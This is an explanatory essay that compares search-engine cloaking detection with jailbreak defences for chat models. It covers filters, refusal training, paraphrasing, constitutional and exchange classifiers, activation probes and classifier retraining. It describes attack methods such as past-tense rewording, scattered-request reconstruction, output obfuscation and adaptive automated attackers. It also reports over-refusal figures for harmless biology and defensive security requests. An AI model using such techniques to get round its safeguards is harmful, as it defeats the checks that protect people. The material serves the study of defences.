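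By 2024 Google was rendering every HTML page it indexed. An engineer on the rendering team called this expensive, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Renders All Pages For Search, Including JavaScript-Heavy Sites*. But Martin Splitt of Google wrote on LinkedIn that the company doesn't track what each page costs, as Search Engine Roundtable (2024) reported. Google said it rendered pages because searchers were missing useful content on honest sites, so it never had to justify the expense by how much spam rendering caught.

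### Separating deceptive differences from harmless ones

Honest sites also send crawlers and visitors different pages. Some leave advertising links out of the crawler's copy, which helps a search engine that treats links as recommendations. In *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, Wu and Davison (2006) call any difference between the two copies syntactic cloaking, and reserve the term semantic cloaking for differences in meaning that are likely to deceive the ranking system. Google's current policy similarly counts a difference as cloaking only if it is intended to manipulate rankings and mislead users.

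Pages also change between visits. A college home page might feature a different professor each time, so comparing one copy fetched as a browser with one fetched as a crawler isn't enough to show cloaking. Wu and Davison wanted two copies of each, to see whether the page varied with the visitor or just with time. Downloading every page on the web four times would take too many resources, so they started with one of each and fetched the other two only if the crawler's copy had about three or more words that the browser's copy lacked. This filter relies on spammers' greed, since they usually stuff the crawler's copy with many popular search terms.

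Wu and Davison ran the filter on 4.38 million pages listed in a large web directory, and only 8.34% went on to the second stage, so the method averaged about 2.2 downloads per page instead of four. A classifier then judged the remaining pages by 162 measurements, such as the number of words and links that appeared in one copy but not the other. Wu and Davison had trained and tested the classifier on 1,285 hand-labelled pages from popular searches. In the tests, 93% of the pages it flagged were deceptive, and it found 85% of the deceptive pages.

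Wu and Davison estimated from the classifier's results that the directory contained more than 50,000 deceptive pages, or slightly over 1%. They corrected for the classifier's errors by checking 400 of the filtered pages by hand, but only 52 of them were deceptive, so the correction is rough. The true number was probably higher, because every visit came from a university network and so the method missed servers that recognized crawlers only by IP address.

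Wu and Davison argued that a spammer could pass the filter only by adding very few words, which would bring little benefit. They were less confident about the classifier and expected to retrain it periodically.

### How long cloaked pages stayed in the results

Wang and colleagues studied how search engines responded to cloaking over time. From March to August 2011, their crawler, Dagger, collected 47 million results from Google, Yahoo and Bing. It searched for trending topics every four hours and a fixed list of 230 drug-related terms every day, and took the top 100 results for each.

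Dagger visited each linked page as a Windows user clicking through from a search, as Googlebot, and as a user arriving directly. It first discarded the almost 90% of pages whose copies were nearly identical. Next it compared the user's copy with the snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows under each result. The snippet comes from the page that the real crawler received, so anyone who searches can see part of that page. Finally, Dagger compared the pages' HTML structure, which changes less often than their text. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 29 of 317 flagged Google results (9%) were pages whose copies differed for innocent reasons.

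Dagger, too, visited from outside addresses, but Wang and colleagues argued that this didn't matter. A server that spots a fake Googlebot still has to send it something. If it sends the page meant for ranking, or a harmless one, that copy will differ from the one users get. Only the scam page would match, and a spammer wouldn't want to show that to a possible investigator. To test this, the researchers revisited 20,000 cloaked pages through Google Translate, which fetches pages from a Google address. More than half used reverse lookups, and Dagger had caught them all. But the sample seems to have included only pages Dagger had already flagged, so it couldn't have revealed any that Dagger had missed. *Cloaker Catcher* (2017), which presents a later detector, argues instead that a detector needs a search engine's real addresses for one copy and real users' addresses for the other.

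The share of cloaked results depended heavily on the search:

| Average share of top 100 results | Google | Yahoo | Bing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trending topics, March to early May | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.25% |
| Drug searches, whole period | 9.4% | 7.7% | 4.0% |

Bing's figures may be low only because spammers weren't targeting it. The researchers found large link farms in Google's and Yahoo's results but not in Bing's. Drug searches stay the same for months, which gives spammers time to raise a page's rank. For one drug search, 61% of Google's results were cloaked, though about 7% was typical. For trending topics, cloaked pages were 4.7 times as common in positions 91 to 100 as in the top ten, which gets most of the clicks.

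Nearly 40% of the cloaked results for trending topics left Google's top 100 within a day, compared with 20% of results in general. After a week the figures were about 65% and 35%. The difference suggests Google was removing or demoting cloaked pages, although some may have dropped because the tricks that raised their rank stopped working. Google was slower with drug searches, where only 30% of cloaked results had gone after two days. Spammers rarely stopped cloaking a page themselves, and more than 80% of the pages were still cloaked after a week.

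Most cloaked results kept their rank for at least 12 hours. Wang and colleagues therefore concluded that cloaking would be profitable if getting a page ranked cost less than the revenue from 12 hours of visitors, which they thought was probably true.

### What cloaking software checked in 2016

Invernizzi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, searched underground forums for the most discussed cloaking programs, obtained ten of them, priced from $167 to $13,188, and analyzed how they worked. The six most sophisticated all checked the visitor's name, address and referring page. Four of the ten used reverse lookups, and three tested whether the visitor could run JavaScript. Two could require a click within minutes of arrival, because crawlers tend to queue links for later and may follow them from another machine. Nearly all the programs could also generate text for the crawler's page,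 often by spinning or copying text from other sites.

Three of the programs used the same list of addresses, sold by subscription for $350 a year. The list held 54,166 addresses, mostly belonging to search engines, and the seller updated it twice a day. Subscribers could send in records of their own visitors to help identify new crawlers, so even a small spammer benefited from what others had noticed. A fourth program had a fixed list of more than 50 million addresses, including those of 30 security companies.

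The programs checked much the same things. Researchers had already published many subtler ways of recognising a browser, but the programs did not use them. Invernizzi and colleagues suggest that the sellers had no reason to improve a product that worked.

To get past all these checks, the researchers built a detector that visits each page with 11 browser set-ups, ranging from a simple program with Googlebot's name and a real Google address to Chrome on a mobile network. Each set-up visits the page three times, making 33 visits in all. The detector compares the copies' text using simhash, the fingerprint method for finding near-duplicates, and also compares images, screenshots, topics and redirects. Because some pages are always changing, it compares the differences between set-ups with the differences between repeat visits by the same set-up.

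The researchers trained and tested the detector on 75,079 pages from popular websites, which they assumed to be honest, and 19,867 pages from shops selling counterfeit luxury goods. It classified 95.5% of the pages correctly and wrongly flagged only 0.9% of the honest ones, but it missed 18% of the shops' pages. The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that flagged nothing would have scored 79%, the share of pages that were honest. However, some of the shops had closed or had never cloaked, so the real miss rate was probably below 18%. The detector also needed labelled examples. A version that sorted pages without them missed 39% of the shops' pages and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the honest ones.

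The detector then flagged 11.7% of 115,071 search results for luxury brands, and 4.9% of 20,506 ads for weight-loss products and popular apps. If it made errors at the same rates as in the tests, the true shares were about 13% and 5%. The researchers chose these subjects because spammers target them, so we can infer little from these shares about ordinary searches.

By retraining the detector without the browsers that could pass a given check, the researchers estimated how often cloaking pages used it:

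| What the server checked | Cloaked search results | Cloaked ads |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the visitor runs JavaScript | 22.4% | 49.6% |
| Google's name or address | 14.3% | 20.7% |
| Whether the visitor clicks on the page | 10.6% | 18.0% |
| The referring page | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| Whether the visitor uses a mobile device | 4.9% | 8.5% |

In their conference slides, Invernizzi and colleagues say that a detector limited to names, addresses and referring pages would catch only about a fifth of the cloaking. Their own method needs 33 visits per page, so they tried removing set-ups one at a time. With only a phone browser, a desktop browser and Googlebot, all visiting from Google or cloud addresses, they still got few false positives but missed about twice as many cloaked pages.

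### Checking the page in the visitor's browser

Invernizzi and colleagues expected spammers to keep adding checks that would be harder to fool, and proposed relying on real visitors instead. A search engine could attach a short summary of the crawler's copy to each link. The visitor's browser would compare it with the page that opened, and warn the visitor if they didn't match. Alternatively, browsers could send summaries back to the search engine. A spammer couldn't hide the scam from a visitor's browser without also hiding it from the visitor. The idea was already about a decade old. Wu and Davison mention a patent by Marc Najork for a similar browser toolbar. The practical problems are that news pages change after the crawler's visit, some pages contain private information, and a spammer could send false reports to get a competitor removed.

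Google brought a related method to Chrome in May 2025, initially for fake technical support pages. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes a small language model on the user's computer that examines suspicious pages as the user sees them. Google checks pages there because some sites hide from crawlers, and because the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so a crawler may never visit it. Chrome runs the model sparingly to limit the load on the computer, and a central service makes the final decision.

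Google seems to regard cloaking as a smaller problem in search than it once was. In November 2021 it published a full list of its crawler's IP addresses. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Googlebot's IP Addresses In JSON File Officially From Google* (2021), John Mueller of Google explained that the old risks around cloaking "seem to have mostly gone away", but he gave no figures.

In phishing, where a fake page steals passwords, cloaking still works well. *From Past to Present* (2025), a survey of ways to detect malicious links, concludes that most detectors do badly against it. *PhishParrot* (2025) cites tests of 23 security crawlers, which were recognizable because their browsers and addresses varied too little. Its own system uses a language model to choose a convincing browser profile for each suspicious site. Phishing may be harder to police than search because a phishing page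 only has to fool a few people before it disappears, while a spam page has to keep its rank through repeated inspections.

Cloaking now also targets AI programs that browse the web. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) compares the pages that sites send to these programs with the pages people see. Its categories include pages with different text, items or prices.

### When a classifier understands less than the model

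Cloaking works when the inspector receives less than the final reader does, or can do less with what it receives. A server can check each visitor's IP address and withhold the real page from the crawler. With a page that depends on JavaScript, everyone receives the same file, but only visitors that can run the code see the result.

A disguised request to a chat model resembles the JavaScript case. The input classifier and the main model receive the same message, but the classifier is usually much smaller because it has to check every message with little compute. The main model may therefore be able to interpret a rare language, an encoding or a roundabout description that the classifier can't. The classifier's score is then based only on the surface of the message, which may look harmless or meaningless.

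This gap can widen even if attackers do nothing. Google's crawler fell more than 1,000 features behind the current browser before the 2019 update. A classifier can fall behind in the same way if a developer upgrades only the main model, for instance to handle more languages.

Checking the reply is similar to rendering a page. Google can run a page's code to see what it shows, instead of working that out from the code. Similarly, a developer can let the main model interpret a disguised request and then check the answer, which is often in plain language even when the request wasn't. The extra computing is modest, since the model has to answer every legitimate request anyway, but the developer does waste the computing spent on replies that the classifier blocks. If the service displays words as the model writes them, the classifier also has to check the reply before it is complete, or the user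 may read the harmful part first. An attacker can also ask for a disguised answer, and the classifier then has to understand text that the user can decode.

Jailbreaking differs from cloaking when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because every request and reply passes through them. A cloaking server could keep the scam page from Google altogether, so Google had no copy to study afterwards. A jailbreaker has no equivalent of the address list or the required click, and has to rely on the classifier mislabelling text it receives in full. If the developer's privacy rules allow, it can also store conversations and have a stronger model reread them later, which may reveal attacks that succeeded at the time.

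A developer can therefore narrow the gap by using a better classifier, or even by having the main model check each exchange. This would make every message more expensive, and a model that understands a request can still misjudge it. A successful jailbreak has already got past the main model's refusal training, so a second copy of that model might make the same mistake.

The developer also sees only what happens on its own service. It can't see what a user does with an answer, or which parts of a task the user has taken to another company's model. If someone runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer, its developer sees none of the exchange.

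## How jailbreak defences perform when requests are reworded

A developer can try to catch a disguised request at several points between the user's message and the model's reply. The table lists the main defences, starting with the ones that depend most on wording.

| Defence | What it judges | What rewording can change |
|---|---|---|
| Word and pattern filters | Words and phrases in the message | Nearly everything the filter checks |
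| Refusal training | The request, as the main model interprets it | How closely the request resembles the training examples |
| Rewording the input | A paraphrase of the request | Only what survives the paraphrase, such as a fictional setting |
| Input classifiers trained on many variants | What the request asks for | The disguise, which may be missing from the training data |
| Output classifiers | The content of the reply | The reply's wording, if the model agrees to disguise it |
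| Activation detectors | The main model's internal state as it works | That state, but only indirectly |

### Filters for words and patterns

A synonym or a translation is enough to get past a filter that looks for phrases from known jailbreaks. Adding more words to the filter's list doesn't help much, because chemists, nurses and novelists use most of the same words for honest purposes.

A perplexity filter catches attacks that a word list can't. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. If the model gives the n tokens of a message (words or pieces of words) the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

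perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

A perplexity filter refuses any message whose perplexity is above a set limit. A message whose tokens each had a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, while an attack string found by an optimisation program might average 1/5,000 per token and score 5,000. *LightDefense* (2025), which presents a later defence, uses this filter as one of its baselines. The filter works only against text that looks strange. A request reworded in fluent English scores about the same as an honest question, and a stricter limit would mostly block people who paste in computer code or write in an unusual dialect.

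### Refusal training and the past tense

Refusal training relies on the main model's judgement, which can fail even when the model understands the request. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) found that models which refused a harmful question in the present tense could answer it when the user asked how people did it in the past. The rewording makes the question sound historical, but a detailed answer is just as useful to someone who wants to do it now.

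The study attributes this to too few past-tense examples in the refusal training. Yet the same training carried over well to other languages and to some encodings, which change far more of the text. The study suggests that models represent a concept in much the same way across languages but need different representations for different tenses. If that is right, the number of words an attacker changes is a poor guide to how well the attack will work.

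Once researchers knew that requests reworded in the past tense could get past a model's refusals, they could easily train a model to refuse them by using past-tense examples. Llama-3 was already fairly robust to these requests when its instructions encouraged refusal. But such training fixes one kind of rewording at a time, and only after somebody has found it.

### Rewording the request before the model reads it

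Defenders can reword requests too. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested a defence in which a second model paraphrases each message and the main model sees only the paraphrase. Optimised attack strings succeeded 96% of the time against Guanaco-7B, a small open model. Paraphrasing cut this to 33%, close to the 31% success rate of harmful requests with no attack string, so it removed almost all of the attack's effect. The remaining successes were due to Guanaco's weak refusal training, which paraphrasing couldn't improve.

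Retokenization, another defence from the same study, keeps the words the same but splits them into unusual tokens. Jain and colleagues reasoned that an optimised string probably depends on one exact combination of tokens, while a model can still read ordinary text split this way.

Both defences work because altering the prompt disrupts the attack more easily than the request. This isn't true of attacks in ordinary prose. If a user wraps a request in a story, a good paraphraser will keep the story, because it is meant to preserve meaning. Paraphrasing also affects honest users. Jain and colleagues warned that it can produce prompts with unexpected properties, and a lawyer who asks about the exact wording of a clause would get an answer about different wording.

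### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Many published defences had been tested only on fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve of them with attacks designed for each. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, didn't limit its computing budget to what an ordinary attacker could afford.

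In all their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes attack texts, scores the results and uses the best texts to make new proposals. In the search version, a language model writes variations on the most successful texts so far. The reinforcement learning version uses the scores to retrain the language model that writes the attacks. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

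| Approach | Defence | Tested against | Success of automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
| Extra instructions to the model | RPO | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Prompt injection | Every case |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
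| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Prompt injection | Over 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Test hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Every case |
| Test hidden from the attacker | MELON | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. MetaSecAlign's was 2% on a fixed set of attacks. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own harmful internal states, was one of the remedies suggested in the past-tense study a year earlier.

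The attackers had some advantages that the public normally lacks. For example, their program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt to get past it. The human contestants had only limited feedback, yet together they succeeded in every scenario they tried. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, so their results are weaker evidence about jailbreaks than the paper's title suggests. The other defences faced prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI model working for somebody else will follow them. Prompt injection may also be harder to detect, because an instruction to delete a file can look normal and is harmful only if the user didn't want the file deleted. The paper found that detectors couldn't flag many of the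 successful texts without also flagging many more harmless texts.

Research on image recognition had already shown that training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection. Nasr and colleagues point out that training protected image models only when a program kept generating new attacks against them as they learned, and only against the kinds of attack the program used.

OpenAI now trains its models in a similar way, with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models have an advantage in tests like these. Attacker models wrote OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models are expected, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Half of the fixed tests came from an attacker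 that OpenAI hadn't used in training, so that half is a better check on whether the training generalises.

On difficult biology test cases, the share of unsafe responses to the most severe requests fell from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra also wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, twice GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.1%.

A later version can also lose some of this robustness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks decline. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening when its separate biology classifiers were turned off, although GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests before its own release. SecureBio told OpenAI,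 which supplied a new variant that refused every request in the test. Variants with all their safeguards on had refused throughout, so the full safeguards would have blocked the test requests even if nobody had noticed the problem.

### Classifiers trained on many versions of the same request

A developer can train a classifier to ignore wording by showing it the same request in many forms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

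1. Researchers write a set of rules, called a constitution, that lists permitted subjects as well as forbidden ones. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, for example, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals isn't.
2. A language model without refusal training writes requests on each subject, along with answers.
3. Other programs translate and paraphrase these texts, put them into the form of known jailbreaks, and combine several of these changes.
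4. A model that has descriptions of known jailbreak techniques invents further attacks.
5. The researchers train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers, adding a large pool of harmless text to reduce false positives.

A forbidden request keeps its label when a program translates or paraphrases it, so the classifier has to learn to score all the versions similarly. To cover a new subject, the researchers can change the rules and generate new data without first collecting real attacks.

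Anthropic tested a prototype defence by inviting 405 people to break it, offering rewards of up to $15,000. Participants had to find a single jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, or more than six with full detail. One apparent success exploited a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

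The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that a company could deploy, covering chemical weapons. It refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. But people had spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, while the deployable version faced only automated tests, so the 2025 results don't show that any single system was both robust and practical.

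### Checking the reply alongside the request

*LightDefense* describes an early output classifier that just asks the main model whether its own reply is harmful and replaces the reply if the answer is yes. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier scores the reply after every token and stops it as soon as the score passes a limit. The researchers could train it on the highest score so far instead of the latest one, because the service can't take back words the user has already read.

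Further testing at Anthropic found two ways around the pair of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls them reconstruction and output obfuscation. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a request through a long, innocent-looking text and has the model reassemble them. The input classifier receives the whole message but may not detect the request. In output obfuscation, the user gets the model to disguise its answer. Some disguised answers can't be understood without the request, which the output classifier doesn't receive.

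These attacks make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard multiple-choice science questions correctly in plain language. Under two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers, it scored 49% and 32.3%, compared with about 25% for random guessing. An attacker who needs many correct steps in a row would get little use from the second attack. The first did much less damage, and the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that do even less.

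To counter both methods, the researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the request together with each new part of the reply. This makes it easier to recognise a scattered request once the model has begun to put it together, and a coded answer when it is read alongside the message that set up the code. In a contest with eight target questions, red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks for the original two classifiers, after 27 hours on average. They found one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run, mainly because it used a larger model to check replies.

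Most messages are harmless, so the researchers then added a first classifier that uses about a third as much compute as the main one. It reads everything and passes about 10% of exchanges to the main classifier. It can flag exchanges readily because a false alarm adds a little computing instead of causing a refusal. Together with more efficient software and newer models, this reduced the compute needed by a factor of 5.4.

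### Reading the model's internal activations

Activation detectors avoid the weaker understanding of a separate classifier by using the main model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. Cunningham and colleagues built a linear probe, a detector that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score z. It then converts z to a probability of harm with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

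The probe's weights are hard to learn because each training label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. If two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability throughout that paragraph. The researchers therefore count the error at each position in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's score at that position. A position with a score of 3 counts 148 times as much as one with a score of −2, so the probe can score the shared opening as harmless with almost no penalty. But a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation counts heavily.

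The researchers also average the scores over 16 tokens during training. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, so the single high score doesn't cause a refusal.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. When they set it to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe beat the smaller classifier and nearly matched the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. For one open model, the researchers calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

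The probe and the larger classifier tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. When a disguise hides a request from the classifier, the probe may still detect it from the main model's activations. But rewording can affect those activations too. If the past-tense study is right that different tenses produce different representations, a probe trained only on present-tense requests might also miss past-tense ones.

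Anthropic's final system runs the probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with the earlier designs. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (old pair = 100) |
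|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is clear, but the counts of jailbreaks are small. If the final system were no better than the old pair, red-teamers would find about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts on average, and would still find one or none about 12% of the time, assuming that attempts are independent. The case for the new designs is stronger if we combine their results, which show 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old pair's rate. This comparison is rough because the researchers changed the questions and rewards between rounds and the systems guarded different models.

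The paper's summary compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The table gives a fairer comparison, because the researchers' own version of the old pair had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

### Safeguards on current models

OpenAI and Anthropic now use several of these defences together. For biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, OpenAI first runs fast classifiers that check only whether a conversation is about one of these subjects. Conversations that are go to a slower reasoning model, which compares the reply with OpenAI's written categories of harm and can block it. A check on the subject should depend less on wording than a check for signs of an attack, because an attacker who disguises a request's purpose may still find it hard to hide that the conversation is about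 viruses.

OpenAI also has activation classifiers for higher-risk uses, introduced with GPT-5.6. If the model's activations suggest that a harmful reply is coming, the service pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to continue. OpenAI has to retrain these classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

Some safeguards depend on the account as well as the message. For users it considers risky, OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of requests and gives its monitors more context. Rewording a single message doesn't change the history that made the account look risky.

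Anthropic often sends a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 flag a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it, which Anthropic calls a fallback. More than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback, according to early Anthropic data in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Search engines make a similar choice when they lower a page's rank instead of removing it. A milder penalty makes false positives less harmful, so the developer can set a stricter threshold for flagging and miss fewer disguised requests. SecurityBrief UK reports that Fable 5 has a wider safety margin than earlier models and blocks some harmless prompts when its classifiers can't tell that they are safe.

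Even a fallback can annoy people who ask ordinary health questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are the same model, but Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity.

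People don't always agree on whether an attack has beaten these systems, and without an agreed scale, both sides can be right. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of Fable 5 giving information on sensitive subjects, including explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this wasn't a jailbreak, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, which takes account of how much capability an attacker gains and across how many tasks.

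### Where robustness to rewording has been shown

The best evidence comes from defences against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's final system and found no jailbreak that made it answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. In a month-long trial in December 2025, the system refused 0.05% of real requests. If Anthropic's earlier classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, as reported in the 2025 paper, the final system's classifiers would add less than 1%.

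Those red-teamers were taking part in a reward programme. Experts outside the programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the previous version, which ran two classifiers in sequence. The final version adds the probe, but its published test was another round of the reward programme. Anthropic has therefore shown robustness against capable people working for tens of hours, but not yet against experts with automated tools.

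For cybersecurity, OpenAI ran something close to a direct test of rewording, in which testers tried systematic variations of established jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. None produced a working exploit on the benchmark, even though the testers had access to the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies for much of the testing. Searches for new techniques did find jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. One part of this testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to a single A100 chip running for 23 years.

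Jailbreaks that ask about weapons are probably easier to block than most. A useful answer has to contain particular technical facts, and rewording the request can't remove them, just as the spinning program couldn't change words that weren't in its dictionary. Few honest users need those facts, so a strict classifier inconveniences few people.

In cybersecurity, defenders need much of the same help as attackers. For example, defenders write proof-of-concept exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. With its default safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed only 2.4% of a set of tasks that involved writing one. It completed 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defensive work. OpenAI checks who the user is because the default safeguards can't distinguish defenders from attackers by their requests.

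## Retraining classifiers as attacks change

The tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards measured how well each system resisted attack at one point in time. A classifier can do worse later even if nobody alters it, because people change what they send and its training data become outdated. Researchers call this drift. A developer can retrain the classifier on newer attacks, but a new jailbreak keeps working until the retrained version is running.

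### From a new attack to a new classifier

Few companies publish how they update their classifiers. One exception is Sangfor, a Chinese security firm whose classifier screens messages for its customers' chat models. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the mostly automatic system that has handled the classifier's main updates since April 2026.

The cycle starts when somebody notices the attack, which is hard because an attack that works is usually one the classifier didn't flag. Sangfor's staff collect new techniques from customers, their own tests, research papers and security forums, since jailbreaks vary too much for automatic detection to be reliable. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company pays people who report jailbreaks, hires contractors to watch forums and black markets, and runs slower,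 stronger classifiers over past conversations. Neither company says how long this step usually takes.

Next, someone has to confirm that the attack works and matters. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined Pliny the Liberator's screenshots of Fable 5 and concluded that the model hadn't produced some of the outputs. The company also had to review recent use for signs that anyone had got past its safeguards. Anthropic's draft severity scale can help staff decide which reports to deal with first. Techniques that are easy to find and use score higher, and staff can raise the rating if no fix is likely soon. At Sangfor, confirming an attack and writing it up with at least 30 examples takes about two hours.

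Thirty examples are too few to train on, so Sangfor has language models write about 4,000 more, half of them harmless. The harmless examples are needed because many attacks use a style that honest people also use. For example, one attack rewrote requests in classical Chinese, and the classifier had to learn that classical Chinese isn't harmful in itself. Writing the examples takes about five hours, and it takes another three to check the labels and discard some of the examples that the current classifier already handles well.

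Training takes about six hours on eight H100 chips. In 2025, Anthropic could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another one or two hours.

A retrained classifier has to be tested on earlier attacks and harmless messages as well as the new attack. Sangfor deploys a new version only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than five points on any earlier one. The F1 score combines the share of harmful messages caught with the share of flags that are correct, so 95% on both gives a score of 95. In an Anthropic test, retraining raised false positives on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought more harmless biology examples would probably fix this, but it would have to write them and retrain the classifier again.

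Deployment can take longer than training and evaluation combined. Anthropic reported delays of days in some cases. It expected the whole process to take one to ten days for many jailbreaks, and weeks or months when an attack exposed a weakness that required a new kind of defence. Its later switch to an exchange classifier looks like one of the slower fixes.

Sangfor's cycle takes about 16 hours, or 24 when a version needs extra training, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. These times don't include the period before anyone noticed the attack.

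A developer can also take a model offline while it retrains the classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended two models for everyone on June 12 because new US export controls barred foreign nationals and it couldn't check users' nationality. It restored access on July 1. By then it had trained a classifier that blocked, more than 99% of the time, a technique described in an Amazon report, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*. The 19-day suspension is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic can retrain, because it lasted until the government lifted its order.

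### How often at least one attack works

Suppose that new working attacks arrive at random, one every T days on average, and that the developer blocks each one D days after its first use. At any given moment, at least one attack works unless none has arrived in the previous D days. The average number of arrivals in D days is D/T, and for random, independent arrivals the probability of having none is exp(−D/T). At least one attack therefore works for this share of the time:

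exposed share = 1 − exp(−D/T).

| Average time between new attacks | Blocked after 2 days | After 7 days | After 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 18% | 50% | 86% |
| 30 days | 6% | 21% | 49% |
| 90 days | 2% | 7% | 20% |

When D is much smaller than T, the share is roughly D/T, so halving the time to block an attack helps about as much as doubling the time between attacks. A developer can therefore make up for a weaker classifier by retraining faster, up to a point.

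The formula assumes that attacks arrive independently and at a steady rate, that every block is complete and permanent, and that the developer can work on any number of attacks at once. D can vary between attacks because the formula depends only on its average. If one discovery tends to prompt several others, the attacks overlap more and the exposed share is lower than the formula gives. The formula also counts an attack known to one person the same as one that thousands use, so it doesn't measure harm.

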